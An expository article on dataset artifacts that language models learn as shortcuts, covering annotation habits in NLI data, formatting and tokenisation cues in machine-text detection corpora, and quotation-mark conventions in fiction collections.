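# Dataset artifacts that language models learn as shortcuts

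## What a dataset artifact is and how it enters a corpus

A dataset artifact is a feature of a text corpus that correlates with the labels because of how people made the corpus, not because it is relevant to the task. Artifacts are usually small details. For example, crowd workers who have to write a false sentence tend to use the word "nobody". The true stories in a fake-news corpus open with a Reuters dateline. One group of novels has curly quotation marks and another has straight ones because the files came from different places. A language model trained on a corpus like these can predict the label from the artifact instead of the content. It then scores well on texts that share the artifact and fails on texts where the artifact is missing or reversed.

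Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. The builders of a corpus normally set aside a random part of it as a test set and train the model on the rest. Both parts went through the same collection process, annotators and cleaning scripts, so they carry the same artifacts. A model that has learned only the artifacts can therefore score as high on the test set as one that has learned the task.

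### Labels, features and spurious correlations

A label is the answer that a dataset assigns to an example, such as "positive" for a film review or "machine" for the author of an abstract. A feature is any property of the input from which a model could compute a prediction: the presence of the word "never", the number of commas, the length of the lines. A feature gives information about a label when

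P(label | feature) ≠ P(label),

that is, when the label is more common or less common among the examples with the feature than in the corpus as a whole.

Every artifact satisfies this inequality, but so do features that nobody would call artifacts. Film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are more often positive than negative. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the aim. The word is useful for sorting film reviews, but a machine meant to understand how language expresses sentiment has to discount it, since "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. When the aim is understanding, they propose a very strict standard, under which every correlation between a single feature and the label counts as spurious.

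Gardner and colleagues' standard is probably too strict as a general definition, and their own data contain an exception. One of their tasks is to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. After the verb "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, as in "to have a fear of heights". This pair of words predicts the answer because of English grammar, and they accept that it is not an artifact.

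A more practical criterion is where the correlation comes from. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten collections of scientific documents used to train and test detectors of machine-written text. In some collections, the human and machine texts differed in line breaks and spaces because of how the files were handled. In others, the formatting was the same, but average word length differed between the human and machine abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat the first difference as spurious and the second as a real difference of style, though they add that stylistic signals can also reverse from one setting to another.

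Terminology in this field varies. Pu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Artifacts in Machine Generated Text*, use "artifacts" for the detectable signatures that a text generator leaves in its output. These are not dataset artifacts in the sense used here, because a detector of machine text is meant to find them. "Spurious correlation" is the wider term for any statistical link between a feature and the label that does not hold where the model will be used, whatever its cause. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe the resulting fault as reliance on signals that correlate with an output without being the reason for it.

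A shortcut is a decision rule that a model builds on an artifact, for instance "if the text contains a double space, answer human". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Robert Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term. It defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world, and it grouped under that name failures that researchers in image recognition, language processing and other areas had reported separately. A familiar example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Mengnan Du and colleagues) later reviewed the work on language.

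### When an error is noise and when it is a cue

Every large corpus contains errors, and most of them give a model nothing to exploit. What matters is how an error falls across the classes. By Bayes' rule,

P(label | feature) = P(label) × P(feature | label) / P(feature).

The last fraction compares the frequency of the feature within one class with its frequency in the whole corpus. If a stray character appears in 5% of the texts of every class, the fraction equals one for each label and the feature carries no information about the label. The same is true of an error that appears in every text. Such errors may damage the content and reduce accuracy somewhat, but a model cannot use them to predict the label, and in that sense they are noise. If the stray character instead appears in 5% of the texts of one class and in no others, it identifies that class with certainty wherever it occurs.

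Three related benchmarks show both situations. M4, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and COLING-2025 GenAI Task 1 all contain human and machine-written abstracts of scientific papers, and each reuses human texts from its predecessor. Voznyuk and Grabovoy counted how many abstracts in each class contain a double space or a line break. A fourth collection, IDMGSP, covers whole papers, but they examined only the introductions. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages with Bayes' rule, assuming the two classes are equally large.

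| Collection | Feature | Human texts with it | Machine texts with it | Human share of the texts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | double space | 100% | 2.2% | 98% |
| SemEval-2024 | double space | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |
| COLING-2025 | double space | 4.3% | 6.8% | 39% |
| M4 | line break | 100% | 53.1% | 65% |
| SemEval-2024 | line break | 100% | 66.3% | 60% |
| COLING-2025 | line break | 90.6% | 26.3% | 78% |
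| IDMGSP | line break | 0% | 24% | 0% |

On the SemEval abstracts, a program that checks only for a double space is right 99% of the time. On the COLING abstracts, the best rule of this kind, which labels any abstract with a double space as machine-written, would be right about 51% of the time, because double spaces occur at similar rates in both classes.

The line breaks show that the absence of a feature can be as informative as its presence. In M4, every human abstract has at least one line break, but so do more than half of the machine abstracts. A line break is therefore weak evidence for a human author, while an abstract without any is certain to come from a machine. In IDMGSP, the association runs in the opposite direction. These patterns come from how the files were handled, not from how machines write.

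Whether a model can learn a cue also depends on its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the units the model works with, because the tokeniser may discard the cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two language models on the same three sets of abstracts. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps repeated spaces and line breaks, so the model could learn the artifact in them, and it scored between 0.995 and 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeBERTa-v3's tokeniser discards them, so that model could not learn the artifact and scored only 0.687 to 0.773.

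### Annotators who write the examples

Annotation artifacts are artifacts that come from the people who write or label the examples. The best-known ones are in datasets for natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To collect many examples, the builders of two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. SNLI's premises were photo captions.

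Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers had fallen into habits to write quickly. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most frequent answer. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for the most frequent answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, it was right on 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. A test that gives a model only part of the input, when that part should not be enough, is called a partial-input baseline.

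To find the words behind these figures, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each class, which is the logarithm of P(class | word) / P(class). It is zero exactly when the word carries no information about the class. Entailed hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers had used in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses added something plausible that the premise left open, often an adjective ("tall", "sad", "popular") or a reason with "because". Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also had "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

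The artifacts in SNLI seem to come partly from the instructions given to workers. The guidelines illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. The sample neutral sentence had the dogs running "to catch a stick", and workers then repeatedly wrote purpose clauses like this one.

The classifier must have combined many weak cues, because each of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI appeared in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions. Hypothesis length was also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

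To test whether full NLI models relied on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The strongest of the three models they retrained scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On one MultiNLI test set, its scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The overall score had therefore overstated the model's ability, though the model had evidently learned to use the premise as well, since 72.7% is far above chance on examples where the workers' habits give a misleading cue or none.

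The examples behind this result may all be correct. "Nobody is outside", for instance, may be a valid contradiction of its premise. The artifact arises because sentences with "nobody" so rarely have another label. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in a MultiNLI training set are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because the problem is the imbalance between labels, deleting examples is a poor remedy. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions with "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new artifact.

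The finding also holds for other datasets and other kinds of annotators. Poliak and colleagues (2018), as reported in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), found that hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most frequent answer on six of ten NLI datasets. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, studied a dataset that physicians had annotated using clinical notes, and found that the physicians had habits too, such as often contradicting a premise by writing that the patient was in good health. Hypotheses written by language models also contain artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers succeeded on three datasets with machine-written hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one generator's sentences also did much better on the other generators'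 sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the generators share some habits.

One might hope that such habits wash out as a dataset grows. Gardner and colleagues show with a small model of data collection that they do not. Suppose that in a fair sample with two labels the word "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative examples. A collector who meets it in a negative example discards the example with probability r and draws another. All the positive examples with the word survive, together with a share 1 − r of the negative ones. Among the examples that contain the word, the proportion of positive ones is then

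P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5, and when r = 1 the word determines the label. The size of the dataset does not affect these values. Gardner and colleagues claim only that discarding examples gives a result similar to what biased annotators produce, not that annotators actually work this way.

A larger dataset makes small biases easier to detect, for a statistician and presumably for a model in training. If a correlation counts as real only when it deviates from an even split by five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one of two labels in 75% of cases, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this type to SNLI and found many more suspicious words than a ranking by mutual information reveals. These included ordinary words such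 as "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

### Labels that a tool assigns

The effect of mislabelled examples depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. An annotator who presses the wrong key one time in twenty does so regardless of the wording, so the mistakes are noise. An automatic procedure makes the same mistake on the same kind of text every time. For example, a program that labels every comment with a swear word as abusive mislabels friendly banter that contains one. It also makes the swear word a perfect predictor of the label, so a model can score 100% by learning the program's rule.

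Gururangan and colleagues cite two datasets in which automatic tools introduced faults, though they give no figures for either. Chen, Bolton and Manning traced faults in the CNN/Daily Mail reading-comprehension corpus to its automatic annotation. The other dataset is a benchmark that tests whether one relation between two things implies another. Its builders used DIRT, an algorithm that finds phrases with similar meanings by comparing the contexts in which they occur. Levy and Dagan found that this severely biased the benchmark in favour of methods that work on the same principle.

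### Classes that come from different sources

Collecting each class from a different source is often convenient. Any difference between the sources then also distinguishes the classes, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

The 20 Newsgroups corpus, a standard test of topic classification since the 1990s, consists of messages from twenty Usenet discussion groups, each labelled with the group in which it appeared. The messages begin with header lines that give the sender's name and address, often an institution, and the subject. Because regular contributors to a group put the same name on many messages, a classifier that reads the headers can assign many messages by recognising the sender. Its accuracy on those messages doesn't measure how well it recognises topics such as hockey or cryptography. Removing the headers leaves other clues of this kind. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that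 some punctuation marks are more frequent in one group than in others because of the contributors' writing styles, and that models use these marks as clues. The clues fail outside the corpus, where the same marks appear in texts on any topic.

In a survey of fifteen studies where people correct a model after looking at explanations of its predictions, five used 20 Newsgroups because it has so many artifacts. A 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues gives some idea of how much artifacts harm a classifier's performance. Crowd workers looked at the words that had most influenced ten predictions and marked those that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and trained the classifier again. The classifier did better on new texts after each of three rounds.

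The punctuation habits of a newsgroup are not errors. They are facts about the people who wrote there, and in a study of authorship they would be legitimate evidence. They become artifacts only because the task is to recognise topics. (Fiction raises the same difficulty in a sharper form, since a punctuation mark in a novel may be the author's choice or the work of a conversion program.)

Research on membership inference offers an example. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a text was in a language model's training data. To evaluate attacks, researchers need texts that were in the data and texts that were not, and in several evaluation sets the two groups came from visibly different distributions. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that simple classifiers can reliably separate the groups without any access to the model.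 Since membership depends on which texts the model was trained on, a classifier without access to the model can succeed only by using differences between the two groups. The paper recommends replacing these evaluation sets with ones in which the training texts are chosen at random.

### Extraction and conversion

Software extracts most of the text in a corpus from web pages, PDFs or scans, and each step can leave preprocessing artifacts. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, has labels for common kinds of damage, including leftover HTML code, broken mathematical expressions, encoding errors, badly parsed tables, and menus or footers mistaken for part of the article. Encoding errors occur when a program decodes a file with the wrong character encoding, which can turn a curly apostrophe into three odd characters. Scanned books add character recognition errors, such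 as "m" where the page has "rn". These artifacts are mostly noise in a general web corpus, but they become a cue to a text's class when only one class has gone through the extractor.

That is usual in corpora of human and machine writing, where the human texts come from the web or older collections and the machine texts come straight from a language model as clean prose. This difference produced the line breaks and double spaces in the abstracts of M4 and its successors. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, the human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source. Their median line has 76 characters, which fits the old 80-column convention. The language models returned each abstract as one unbroken block, with a median line of about 480 characters.

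To measure how well such differences predict a text's class, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, none of which identifies a word. On the three sets of abstracts, the classifier scored between 0.951 and 0.997 in macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the classes. When they rewrote all texts to the same format, its score fell to between 0.729 and 0.752. On the other seven collections, the same step changed the score by at most 0.027.

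HC3, one of the first large corpora for detecting ChatGPT's writing, has a smaller trace of the same type. For *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected questions with human answers and put the same questions to ChatGPT through its website. The English part has 58,546 human answers, of which 51,336 come from ELI5, an existing dataset of explanations from Reddit. The human and ChatGPT answers therefore entered the corpus by quite different routes.

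In *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the human answers have spaces before punctuation marks, as in "best sellers .", and that ChatGPT's answers do not. A human reader passes over the space, but it changes RoBERTa's input because the tokeniser encodes a full stop directly after a word as token 4 and a full stop after a space as token 479. Tian and colleagues tested a rule that classified single sentences from the corpus as human-written if they contained token 479. The rule's F1 score, which combines the share of human sentences it finds with the share of its hits that are correct, was 82.12%.

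They remark that this is better than the 81.89% that Guo and colleagues reported for a RoBERTa detector on sentences. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because that detector had been trained on whole answers and was then tested on single sentences. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model on sentences, it reached 98.43%. One token therefore cannot explain everything that a detector finds in HC3, though some of the 98.43% may well depend on it.

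Guo and colleagues checked for giveaway words by removing all sentences with expressions such as "Nope" or "AI assistant" and retraining the detector. On whole answers, its score fell only from 99.82% to 99.79%. They reasonably took this as a sign that the detector does not depend on such words. But the filter would not remove other giveaways, such as a space before a full stop.

The spaces probably came from the existing datasets that supplied most of the human answers in HC3. Many older language datasets store text after a program has split it into words and punctuation marks and joined the pieces with spaces. Tian and colleagues report the fault but do not trace its cause. They recommend that later users remove the spaces before training on the corpus.

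Like HC3, other datasets for detecting machine text have quality problems. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), a survey of these datasets, concludes that every one it analysed failed at least one of its quality checks. The checks cover more than formatting, so failing one doesn't necessarily mean that a dataset has an artifact like the one in HC3. But the failures do make a high detection score on any of these datasets hard to trust on its own.

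### Truncation

Corpus builders often shorten texts to a common length, partly so that length can't be used to tell the classes apart. In two of the ten collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, length alone separated human from machine texts fairly well. But shortening texts can replace one cue with another. In the English part of HC3, the average human answer has about 143 words and the average ChatGPT answer about 198. Cutting every answer off after 150 words would presumably shorten more of the machine answers, and most of those would then end mid-sentence, without a full stop. The difference in length would be smaller, but a missing full stop would now be a sign of machine text.

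*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) guards against an artifact at the ends of texts by cutting each one at the first full stop, question mark or exclamation mark after 150 words, so that human and machine texts alike end with a complete sentence. The paper names missing final punctuation as a trivial cue that detectors could exploit, but does not report a detector that did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that in another corpus of human and machine writing, the machine texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

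## Quotation marks and punctuation in collections of fiction

Most English novels contain a lot of dialogue and put quotation marks around it. *Pull out all the stops* (Darmon, Bazzi and colleagues, 2020) counted ten kinds of punctuation in 14,947 English texts from Project Gutenberg, a free digital library of mostly old books. On average, quotation marks made up 17.5% of the marks in a text, behind only commas (42.5%) and full stops (28.3%). Their share clustered around two values, about 10% and about 25%. The paper doesn't explain the clusters, but the amount of dialogue is a likely reason.

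The form of quotation marks depends heavily on where a text came from. American publishers normally use double marks, while many British publishers use single ones. French novels often introduce speech with a dash or put it between angled marks (« »). Two editions of the same novel can therefore differ on every page, as with *Harry Potter*, which has single marks in the British edition and double marks in the American one.

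Digitisation adds further differences. For many years, Project Gutenberg's volunteers typed books in ASCII, a basic character set without curly quotation marks or long dashes, so they used straight marks and double hyphens instead. E-book software often turns straight marks into curly ones by treating a mark after a space as an opening mark and a mark after a letter as a closing one. This fails for words like 'em and 'tis, which begin with an apostrophe that should curl the other way. Language models also tend to punctuate fiction in their own ways, so the quotation marks alone may separate the human stories in a corpus from the machine-written ones.

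### One line of dialogue in four forms

A tokeniser treats straight and curly quotation marks differently. RoBERTa, the model in several of the detection experiments above, uses the tokeniser of an older model, GPT-2. This tokeniser starts from the bytes that encode the text and joins byte sequences that were common in the data used to build it. A straight quotation mark takes up one byte, while a curly mark or a long dash takes up three. The table shows what the tokeniser does with the same four words.

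| Form | Line | Tokens | Treatment of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight double | `"Don't go," she said.` | 8 | The opening mark is one token. The comma and the closing mark together are one token. |
| Curly double | `“Don’t go,” she said.` | 13 | Each curly mark becomes two tokens. |
| Curly single | `‘Don’t go,’ she said.` | 13 | Each curly mark becomes two tokens. The closing mark and the apostrophe are the same character. |
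| Dash | `—Don’t go, she said.` | 10 | The dash is one token. Nothing marks the end of the speech. |

The apostrophe matters as much as the quotation marks. "Don't" becomes two tokens with a straight apostrophe and four with a curly one. Contractions and possessives are common in almost all fiction, so even a story without dialogue can show which convention its file follows.

The last two forms also make dialogue harder for programs to identify. In the single-quoted line, the apostrophe in "Don’t" is the same character as a closing quotation mark, so a program needs context to distinguish them. In the line with a dash, only the wording shows that "she said" belongs to the narrator.

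### Author, generating model or processing error

Unusual or missing punctuation can come from the author, a language model's habits, or damage to the file. James Joyce introduced speech with dashes in *Ulysses*, and Cormac McCarthy left out quotation marks in *The Road*. A program that standardizes such deliberate punctuation destroys part of the work.

More ordinary punctuation can also distinguish authors. Darmon and colleagues removed all the words from their texts and tried to recognise the author from the remaining marks. One of their measures records which marks follow each other:

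share(i, j) = number of times mark i is directly followed by mark j / number of marks in the text.

Darmon and colleagues measured how often each pair of punctuation marks occurs in sequence, ignoring the words between them. In a short passage by Ursula K. Le Guin with twelve punctuation marks, for example, a full stop is the next mark after a full stop twice, so the share for this pair is 2/12. Ten kinds of marks give a hundred such shares for each text. To identify who wrote a new text, the researchers compared it with each author's average profile and also trained neural networks on the profiles. The corpus had 651 authors, and the researchers describe their attempts to recognize them as particularly successful. These pairs of marks seemed to be the most informative of the six measures they tried.

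They caution that the punctuation of a published book usually comes from both the author and the editors, and they did not try to separate the two. The experiment could not have done so anyway, because a publisher's house style can appear in an author's books in both the training set and the test set. The result therefore shows that books by the same author tend to have similar punctuation, but not whether the author or the editors chose it.

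A detector of machine text can fairly use a model's habits, such as putting spaces around dashes, as evidence, but those habits may not last. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) note in *StoryScope* that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer long dashes than earlier versions. A detector that relied on dashes to recognise GPT's writing would have become less reliable with that release.

Processing errors are common enough in Project Gutenberg's texts that Darmon and colleagues had to account for them when designing their study. The raw files did not consistently distinguish opening from closing quotation marks, whether double or single. They also mixed up hyphens, short dashes and long dashes. Some double quotation marks appeared as Unicode codes, and some spaces between words and punctuation marks were missing. Darmon and colleagues repaired some of these faults, merged all quotation marks into one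 category, and left dashes, hyphens and apostrophes out of the analysis.

They also deleted every text without double quotation marks, although they acknowledge that many of these texts may have been legitimate. This is understandable in a study of 14,947 texts, which nobody could check by hand. But the filter cannot distinguish a damaged file from a British novel that uses single quotation marks, or from a novel whose author deliberately omitted them. Such filtering can therefore remove certain styles from a corpus entirely.

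These faults also matter for research on dialogue. Two annotated corpora used in it, LitBank and the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, take their novels largely from Project Gutenberg. A program that finds speeches by pairing quotation marks can miss a speech, or run two together, when a mark is absent or faces the wrong way. Darmon and colleagues did not examine either corpus, so their findings don't show how many errors remain after annotation.

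The best evidence about a doubtful mark is the printed page or a scan of it. If the mark is on the page but not in the file, processing removed it. If the file matches the page, a second edition from another publisher can help show whether the author or an editor chose the mark. When no edition of a novel puts quotation marks around dialogue, the author almost certainly chose to leave them out. Marks that change from double to single between the New York and London editions reflect house style.

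Even without the printed book, the pattern of quotation marks can help distinguish an author's choice from damage to the text. An author who avoids quotation marks usually does so throughout a book. Damage is more likely to be patchy, or to occur at places determined by the file's formatting rather than the writing, such as the ends of lines. It also tends to affect books by unrelated authors that went through the same conversion program. An unpaired mark alone is weak evidence of damage, because when a speech runs over several paragraphs, English convention puts an opening mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end of the last one.

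Researchers can check the quotation marks in machine-written stories against the model's raw output, saved before any script changed it, just as they would check a digitized book against the printed page. If the raw output is no longer available, they can generate new stories with the same model and check whether the same marks appear. If they don't, the original marks may have come from file processing.

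### Recognising machine-written fiction from words alone

Even without these cues, simple programs can separate some human fiction from machine fiction very accurately. In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) cut six detective novels by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, all from Project Gutenberg, into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each excerpt, keeping the key details and roughly the same length.

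Suvanto and colleagues trained five classifiers on counts of single words and punctuation marks, ignoring their order. Accuracy on the test excerpts ranged from 93.1% for a random forest to 98.1% for a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word. They also showed 119 volunteers five pairs, each with an original and its rewriting, and asked which one a machine had written. The volunteers answered 297 of 595 questions correctly, or 49.9%, which is about what guessing would produce.

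Suvanto and colleagues knew that punctuation could reveal the answer, so they converted quotation marks and dashes to a consistent form and kept most other punctuation. In preliminary experiments, they tried the standard tokeniser from the software library scikit-learn, and also tried the texts without punctuation or capital letters. Accuracy was about the same each time.

This is good evidence that the classifiers didn't need quotation marks. It doesn't show how much they would have used the original marks, because none of the three versions contained them. The scikit-learn tokeniser discards punctuation by default, so that run had no quotation marks either. Testing this would require at least one run with the marks exactly as they were in the novels and in GPT-4.1's output.

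Suvanto and colleagues may also have left a cue at the ends of the excerpts when they cut the novels. They always cut at a full stop, because the novels contained so much direct speech that quotation marks were unreliable places to cut. When speech ends with a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark, this method leaves the mark out of the excerpt. In two pairs printed in the paper, the original excerpt ends without a closing mark, while GPT-4.1's version ends with one. If this happened often, a quotation mark at the end would be a strong sign of machine text. This cue cannot explain their results, since the classifiers did not use word order and did equally well without punctuation. But a model that uses word order, like RoBERTa, could learn it from the same excerpts.

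To see which words the linear classifier relied on, Suvanto and colleagues examined 190 frequent words that were at least three times as common in one class as in the other. Most of them reflected GPT-4.1's tendency to replace plain words with less common synonyms. Where the novelists wrote "said", it often wrote "remarked" or "responded", and it used 14 of the 17 dialogue verbs on the list more often than they did. The novelists more often used simple words such as "good", "bad" and "beautiful".

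This habit also made the machine's vocabulary more varied as a whole. Suvanto and colleagues measured the variety with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the text that consists of the token t. Entropy is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary. It was 9.16 bits for the rewritten texts and 8.88 bits for the originals.

The classification did not depend on any single word. When Suvanto and colleagues removed 100 of the most frequent words with large weights, accuracy fell from 98% to about 88%, still far above chance. They conclude that the classification is robust and hard for a dishonest author to evade because it uses many cues at once.

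That conclusion probably goes too far, because some of the cues come from the choice of novels. Christie and Sayers, British authors writing in the 1920s and 1930s, spelled "today" as "to-day" and "realize" as "realise". They never used "exited" in the training excerpts, while GPT-4.1 used it 61 times. Because these differences reflect when and where the novels were written, they would not distinguish a living American novelist from a language model, which makes them dataset artifacts for general detection. Suvanto and colleagues classified only a handful of the 190 words as old-fashioned or British, but they note that other pairs, such as "cried" and "exclaimed", may also reflect changes in the language. The test excerpts came from the same twelve novels as the training excerpts, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about other authors.

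### Recognising machine-written fiction from its plot

Russell and colleagues tried to avoid surface cues altogether by classifying stories by what happens in them and how they are told. They took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of e-books converted to plain text. For each story, a language model wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Five other models then wrote a story from each prompt. The models refused a few times, and the resulting corpus had 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words.

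Russell and colleagues' system, StoryScope, turns each story into answers to fixed questions. To find the questions, they set aside 600 stories and had GPT-5.1 summarise each one in a template with fields for characters, plot, setting, time and other aspects of narrative. GPT-5.1 then compared the summaries of stories written from the same prompt and proposed questions on which the human and machine versions differed. Removing duplicates left 304 questions. One is how often the story jumps in time, rated from 1 to 5, and another is whether the ending depends on the protagonist's choice or on outside events.

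Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every story in full and answered the questions. The final classifier received only the answers. For the main experiment, Russell and colleagues also left out 47 questions about style, such as sentence rhythm. With the remaining 257, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% in separating human from machine stories. It reached 85.8% with only 39 questions about style and 96.0% with all 304. The machine stories tended to explain their themes and to follow a single, tidy plot. The human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

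This design prevents the classifier from using a curly quotation mark directly, since no question asks about one, but the marks could still have influenced it indirectly. Gemini 3 Flash read the original text, including its punctuation, before answering. If a surface feature made a story seem machine-written, that could have shifted the answers to vaguer questions, such as how openly the story states its moral. Russell and colleagues found that Gemini's answers were consistent over repeated runs and, on a sample of 240, agreed well with human judgements (Cohen's kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but they don't test the influence of punctuation specifically.

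Russell and colleagues also tested the classifier on stories edited for style. It scored 93.9%, about the same as before. This supports their claim that differences in plot and structure survive a change of wording. The experiment does not test quotation marks, because the classifier received no punctuation.

Quotation marks could have mattered more in the systems that Russell and colleagues used for comparison, because those systems worked on the text itself. ModernBERT, a language model that they trained on the stories, scored 99.9%, although it read at most 512 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. A classifier with 144 measures of style, including sequences of characters, scored 99.8%. These scores may reflect real differences in prose. But the human stories had gone through e-book conversion and the machine stories had not, so the systems may also have learned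 traces of the conversion.

### Recognising the laboratory behind a story

Differences in punctuation may also help to identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using 34 models from 11 laboratories. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, which gave 2,542 texts after a few refusals. Five language models acted as detectors. Each received a single text, with no list of candidates, examples or web access, and had to name the developer, model family and exact version that wrote it.

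The table shows the percentage of texts that each detector classified correctly. The "big three" are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

| Detector | Right laboratory, all texts | Right laboratory, big three | Right laboratory, other eight | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
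| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The detectors scored almost 100% on texts from the big three, but they also named these laboratories for many texts from other companies. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". The low scores for exact models are partly due to the models' release dates. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts from the three oldest models, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026.

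Desai and colleagues collected the features that the detectors mentioned in their explanations and built a profile of each laboratory. The three strongest detectors agreed on several punctuation habits. They associated GPT with curly quotation marks and with leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes.

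These profiles come from the detectors' explanations, not from character counts, and a detector's stated reason may not be what determined its answer. The habits are also not very specific. Curly marks may suggest GPT when all the candidates are language models, but many human e-books have them too. They would point to a machine if the human texts in a corpus had straight marks, but to a human if the corpus contained modern e-books and models that write straight marks.

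A model can also pick up another model's stylistic habits through distillation, in which developers train it on the other model's output. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from Chinese companies, to Claude. These texts had the same spaced dashes as Claude's, according to Gemini 4 Argon's output. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with public reports of distillation from Claude. Whatever the cause, a spaced dash is weak evidence that Claude itself wrote a text.

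Desai and colleagues reused about a fifth of their stories from other projects. They took the stories for five models from StoryScope and those for two more from IdeaLens. Their description of the data does not mention converting the stories from all sources to the same format, so the quotation marks may also differ by source.

Fable 5.2 correctly identified one of the reused StoryScope texts as the work of Gemini 3 Flash, partly because of its mixed apostrophes and trailing spaces. The spaces could come from Gemini or from a script that processed the files, and one story isn't enough to tell which.

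The published figures rule out the simplest version of this concern. Google had five models in the experiment, so StoryScope supplied only about 20% of the stories by Gemini. Desai and colleagues listed a habit only if a detector flagged it in at least 25% of a laboratory's texts of one kind. Mixed quotation marks passed this threshold for stories with both Opus 5.5 and Argon as the detector, so each must have flagged them in some of the newly generated stories too. Those stories presumably all went through the same process, so the mixed marks are more likely to be a real habit of Gemini.

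The detectors probably don't depend on mixed quotation marks, though. Opus 5.5 recognised Google's models in 373 of 374 texts, about two thirds of which were news articles and opinion pieces. In Desai and colleagues' examples, the mixed marks appear only among the features of stories. If they are rarer in other texts, Opus 5.5 must have recognised Gemini there by other means.

The main results of these three studies do not isolate the effect of quotation marks. To measure it for the laboratories, researchers would have to give the detectors each story twice, once with its original marks and once with all marks converted to the same form, and compare the answers.

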